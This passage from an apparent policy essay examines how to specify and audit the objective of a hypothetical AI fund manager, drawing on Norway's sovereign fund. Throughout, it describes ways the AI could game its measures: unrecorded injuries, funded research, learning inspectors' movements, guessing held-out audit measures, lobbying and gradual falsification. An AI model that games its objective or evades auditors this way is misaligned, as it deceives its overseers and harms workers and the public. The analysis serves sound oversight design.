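Bams and van der Kroft found that ratings rose with companies' promises and had little connection with results. The Council on Ethics also found, in meetings with about 125 companies, that companies don't necessarily put their strategies into practice. It therefore started asking for whistleblowing reports, action plans and evidence that the company had carried out the measures.

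Engert (2023) argues in *ESG Ratings* that a rating can either inform investors about financial risk or guide those willing to give up some return for a social benefit. It can't do both well, because the two purposes require different information. An AI fund would need ratings of social benefit, but MSCI mainly sells ratings of financial risk. The fund would also be by far the rater's largest customer, which would make it hard for the rater to give it bad news.

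The best argument for using commercial ratings is their breadth. Raters already cover thousands of companies and hundreds of subjects, and would notice some problems that the fund's designers had forgotten. The fund could get that benefit by reading the ratings without rewarding anyone for higher scores.

### An average of several ratings

Averaging the raters' scores would make the fund less vulnerable to any one rater. If one of six raters changes its formula and raises a company's score by a standard deviation, the average rises by only a sixth of that. Averaging would also remove much of the random noise.

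It would not remove the effect of polished reporting, which influences all the raters. If one AI system wrote every company's report equally well, polish might no longer distort comparisons between companies, but it could raise all their scores together. The designers would see scores improve steadily across the economy and couldn't tell from the ratings how much of the improvement came from better writing.

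Gaming would therefore most likely focus on whatever most raters reward, such as policies and memberships. An average of several rankings also has the same flaw as a single ranking when one fund owns all the companies.

Disagreement between raters may be more useful than their average. If five raters think well of Tarn Mill and one thinks it dangerous, an inspector should probably visit. The designers would lose that signal if the manager had a reason to press the raters to agree.

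### Physical totals

A physical total is the sum of a quantity, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide or the number of serious injuries, across everything the fund owns. Its meaning is plain, so an outsider with other data can show when it is wrong.

Norway's coal rule shows why absolute quantities matter. When the rule began in 2016, it covered companies with more than 30% of their business in thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn. A large mining group could dig up more coal than a specialist and still stay under 30%. In 2019 Norway added absolute limits, which are now 20 million tonnes of coal a year or 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity.

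The coal rule had led to 65 exclusions by the end of 2025, more than any other criterion. The climate rule covers "unacceptable" greenhouse gas emissions without defining them, and has led to the exclusion of only four companies, all Canadian, according to Tveitdal. This shows that a rule with no threshold may lead to few exclusions. It doesn't prove that numerical thresholds work better than judgement, because coal companies may simply be easier to identify.

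Limits on each company still leave a loophole. A group that mines 24 million tonnes of coal but earns only 10% of its income from it could split into two independent companies that mine 12 million tonnes each, and both would pass. A total across the whole fund would still be 24 million tonnes.

A total also has to count the harm itself. ESG Post's *Norway’s sovereign wealth fund cuts ESG-driven divestments in 2025* (2026) reports that 2050 net-zero targets covered 74% of the emissions the Norwegian fund finances through its holdings. That figure measures promises, and it could reach 100% before emissions fell at all.

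A manager would most likely game the measure by moving harm outside the boundary or leaving some of it unrecorded. Injuries are easy to leave out, because a supervisor can send a worker home and write nothing down. A power station's emissions are easier to check, because sensors can measure them. A manager could also reduce the total by producing less, which is good if production mainly causes pollution but bad if the product is hospital treatment. The return term would discourage such cuts only where the product was profitable.

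A list of totals also doesn't tell the manager how many tonnes of carbon to accept in exchange for one fewer injury.

### Harms priced in money

Prices answer that question. The manager maximises:

financial return − (price of harm 1 × amount of harm 1) − (price of harm 2 × amount of harm 2) − …

Suppose the manager is considering three plans for Tarn Mill. The annual figures are invented. The last two columns show the net result, first at €100 per tonne of carbon dioxide and €0.5 million per serious injury, then at €60 per tonne and €0.7 million per injury.

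| Plan | Return | Carbon dioxide | Serious injuries | Net at €100 and €0.5m | Net at €60 and €0.7m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on machines | −€0.8m | No change | −2 | +€0.2m | +€0.6m |
| Electric dryers | −€1.6m | −20,000 tonnes | No change | +€0.4m | −€0.4m |
| Faster production line | +€1.3m | No change | +2 | +€0.3m | −€0.1m |

The manager adopts all three plans under the first set of prices, including the one that injures two more people a year, but installs only the guards under the second. A committee might find either set reasonable, and the fund would apply whichever one it was given to every company in the economy.

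A manager would most likely try to game the prices assigned to harm, which would depend on research about health, climate and what people will pay to avoid danger. If the manager supplied or funded that research, it could gain more from one favourable study than from years of safety work. A manager could also claim credit for harm it had supposedly avoided, as sellers of carbon credits do, so the term should price only harm that happens.

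Prices can also be unfair. If they are based on what people would pay to avoid a harm, poisoning a poor district is priced lower than poisoning a rich one, because poorer residents can afford to pay less.

The best defence of prices is that any single objective involves these trade-offs. Engert points out that a social rating reflects a ranking of political priorities, whether or not the rater states it. A parliament can debate a price of €0.5 million for an injury much more easily than a weight buried in a rating. The designers would still have to decide whether some harms should face a fixed prohibition instead of a price, as tobacco production did in Norway's fund.

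### No social term

The manager could also pursue return alone, while laws and taxes deal with the harm. This is roughly Norway's position. If the state taxes carbon dioxide at €100 a tonne, the electric dryers cost the mill €1.6 million a year and save it €2 million in tax, so a manager that seeks only profit installs them. The sums are the same as with a priced term, but a tax authority measures the emissions, courts settle disputes, and the tax also applies to households and foreign-owned firms.

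The best argument for this arrangement is that the manager has no part in defining harm. The arrangement also leaves political choices to people whom voters can remove.

But the laws have to be good enough. If fines were as small as the typical American penalty for a labour violation, a manager pursuing return would treat them as a running cost. The law would also have to stop a single owner of all the supermarkets from raising their prices, which ordinary competition law may not do because it is designed for markets with competitors.

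The most likely form of gaming is therefore lobbying, and the state might be easy to persuade. Suppose the treasury receives both the carbon tax and the fund's profits. When Tarn Mill installs the dryers, the treasury loses €2 million in tax and gains €0.4 million in profit, so it is €1.6 million worse off. The climate benefit doesn't appear in its accounts. A finance minister who is short of money would have a reason to keep the tax low.

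Norway mostly avoids this conflict because its fund owns foreign companies, while Norwegian taxes fall mainly on domestic ones. Even so, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance reports that transfers from the fund pay for about 27% of the central government's 2026 budget. A fund that owned most of the domestic economy could pay for much more, but strict laws would then cut the state's income.

Physical totals look like the best place to start, partly because prices and taxes depend on them too. A carbon tax, for example, charges the right amount only if the tonnes emitted are counted accurately. So whichever option the designers chose, they would need accurate totals, and someone other than the manager should produce them.

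### Data the manager doesn't produce

Satellites can measure some kinds of air pollution, hospitals record injuries, and a river authority can test the water below Tarn Mill, all without relying on the mill's own report.

Researchers are also trying to predict how much a company should be emitting. In *The Price of Greenwashing*, Bose and Bouraoui (2026) trained a model on American companies' finances and on EPA emissions data for individual plants. The model estimates a company's expected emissions, with a margin of error, from its size, investment, profitability and similar figures. They treat emissions below that range as a sign of greenwashing, and report that companies further below it later had lower market values and profits.

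This could be an easy way to choose which companies to inspect, but it can't show that a company lied. A mill that has installed cleaner equipment would also emit less than would be predicted from its finances. Bose and Bouraoui say their results prove that investors punish deception, but an association between the shortfall and later valuations can't prove that. The plants also report their own emissions to the EPA. In an AI fund, the same manager would control both the emissions reports and the financial accounts, so it could make them consistent.

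Independent data would need an independent organisation to collect them. Norway's arrangement is weak on this point, although the guidelines require the council to work independently. Norges Bank, which manages the fund, nominates the council's members, including its chair. The finance ministry, which is responsible for the fund, appoints them, pays them and sets their budget. This may work well among people who respect each other's roles. With an AI manager, it would be safer if a body with no stake in the fund's results chose the members, and if their budget didn't depend on the fund's profits.

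Independent measurement could still fail through side payments. When China paid private firms to run its air monitors, city governments influenced some of them by offering other contracts. If the AI fund owned most of the economy, it would also own nearly every other client and landlord of a monitoring firm, and nearly every future employer of its staff. Public inspectors with secure careers would be safer than contractors, though they cost more and can become complacent.

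Independent data may also be poor. The Council on Ethics reports that its databases now cover more companies and languages, but it isn't clear whether the underlying information has improved. Journalists in some countries have less freedom or face more threats than they did ten years ago. The council also expects AI to make information easier to gather and to manipulate.

### Inspections the manager can't predict

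Random inspections are most powerful against falsification on a large scale. If inspectors visit a random 2% of sites each year, and always recognise a false record when they see one, the chance that they miss all of *m* falsified sites is about:

0.98^*m*

The chance that every falsified site escapes detection is 90% if there are five, 36% if there are 50, and less than 2% if there are 200, so a manager that cheated systematically would almost certainly get caught. Because one manager runs every site, a single proven case would also be a reason to doubt the other sites, which isn't true when thousands of separate companies report their own figures.

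A random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of how much cheating there is. If 2,000 visits turn up 40 false records, about 2% of all sites probably have them, give or take 0.6 percentage points. Visits to the riskiest sites would find more problems per visit but couldn't give that estimate, so a good programme would include both kinds of visit. Norway's council concentrates on the highest-risk companies and has contacted about 60 a year, less than 1% of the portfolio. It has to publish its principles for choosing cases, which is fair to companies but also lets them see what attracts attention.

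The cost of these visits looks manageable for a fund that owns most of an economy. If it had 100,000 sites and visited 2% of them each year, at €10,000 per visit (an invented figure), it would spend €20 million annually.

The calculation fails if the manager knows who is coming to inspect. It might find out by owning the railway that sells the inspectors their tickets and the hotel where they stay. Inspectors might also avoid the most dangerous sites, as Norway's investigators sometimes have to, and a manager that noticed the pattern could put the worst work there. An inspector who visits a mill on a quiet day may also find nothing wrong, even if the mill is dangerous at night.

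### Measures kept out of the objective

Auditors could hold back some measures and never use them to reward the manager. Machine learning researchers similarly test a system on examples it didn't see in training.

Suppose the objective penalises recorded injuries at mills, and the auditors separately track hospital admissions for crushed hands, long-term sick leave and early disability pensions. If recorded injuries fall by 40% and the admissions fall by 35%, the mills have probably become safer. If the admissions don't fall at all, the mills have probably changed how they record injuries. Cornaggia and Cornaggia similarly used toxic releases to check whether higher ESG scores meant better conduct.

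Reserving a good measure for the auditors means the designers can't also use it as a target, even if it is the best one available. Hospital admissions, for example, may be a better guide to safety than the mill's own accident book. But if the manager optimises every good measure, the auditors will have none left for checking its results.

The auditors also reveal a secret measure whenever they act on it. If they cut the manager's reward after comparing hospital admissions, the manager learns that admissions count and could then send injured workers to a company clinic. A capable AI might guess the measure before anyone used it, since the number of ways to count injured people is limited. The auditors could rotate their measures or pick them at random from a long list. They could also favour records that the fund doesn't control, though these may be hard to find if the fund owns the hospitals.

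An AI fund's auditors should keep their measures from the manager during the year and publish everything afterwards so that others can check their work, although the manager would learn something from each publication. Norway's interim arrangement is a poor model because the council gives its risk assessments to the manager and doesn't publish them, though Norway's committee wants the public to keep learning which companies the fund excludes and why.

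### A limit on what a term can earn

A powerful optimiser tends to pick plans whose forecasts contain large errors. The designers can reduce this by limiting how much the manager gains from any one term. Here are three invented plans, with the improvement and the cost in the same units:

| Plan | Forecast improvement | Real improvement | Cost | Net without a limit | Net with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
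| Ordinary safety programme | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan with a gross error | 60 | 0 | 5 | 55 | 5 |
| Real breakthrough | 30 | 30 | 12 | 18 | −2 |

The limit makes the manager choose the ordinary safety programme instead of the plan with the error. But it also makes the manager reject the breakthrough, which would have done nearly four times as much good. People could review plans that exceed the limit and approve the convincing ones, if there were few enough to read.

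The designers could base the limit on past rates of improvement. If injuries in heavy industry have never actually fallen by more than 10% in a year, the objective could exclude any improvement beyond that until auditors had confirmed it. The limit should apply only to gains, because if it also capped the penalty for causing harm, a manager that had already reached the cap could poison another river without further penalty.

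A small weight on the whole term is a simpler safeguard. In the effort model, a weaker reward does less damage when gaming gets in the way of real work, but also less good when it doesn't. With a very small weight, the manager would mostly pursue return, and the social term would be largely for show. A limit doesn't stop slow gaming either, because a manager that can't gain from falsifying a 60% improvement this year can still falsify 10% every year for six years.

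### Changing the measure without rewriting the past

Any measure will need correcting as people discover what it leaves out. Refinitiv's rewritten scores show how not to do this.

The AI fund's measurers could keep every figure as first published and, when a definition changes, report both the old and new versions for a few years. Suppose the fund's companies record 100 serious injuries in 2030, not counting contractors. In 2031 the measurers add contractors, and the total is 140. Under the old definition it would have been 95. With both figures, people can see that injuries fell by 5% on the old definition. With only the new one, injuries seem to have risen by 40%, and the manager has a good excuse to dismiss the number.

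The overlap costs money because somebody has to collect two sets of data. It also lets the manager choose between two results when it describes its record, so the measurers should decide beforehand which one determines the reward.

Norway's exclusion list shows how a change in rules can look like a change in companies' conduct. Of the 88 exclusions on the advice of the Council on Ethics, 13 resulted from changes to the guidelines. Since November 2025, Norges Bank has been able to remove companies from the list but not add any, according to the interim guidelines and the council. The list can therefore only shrink for now, however companies behave. If Norway adopts the committee's proposal on nuclear weapons, some American and European missile manufacturers could return to the fund without changing what they make.

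Even simple counts need a stated definition. NBIM, which manages the Norwegian fund, sometimes sells shares in companies whose social or environmental problems look like a financial risk. For 2025, its report *Ansvarlig forvaltning 2025* lists 58 "risk-based" sales, while ESG Post counts 49 companies whose shares the fund sold because of sustainability concerns.

It also matters who can change the rules and how quickly. Norway's parliament voted on 4 November 2025, and the interim guidelines took effect on 7 November. Foreign pressure and a real change in the world had both helped prompt the review, and it would be hard to write a rule that allowed for one but not the other. An AI fund could require a year's notice before any change to its measures, which would make it harder for a government to drop an embarrassing one. But the manager would then have a year to exploit every flaw the notice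 described. A reasonable compromise would be to immediately stop paying the manager for exploiting a newly discovered loophole, and to require the year's notice for all other changes.
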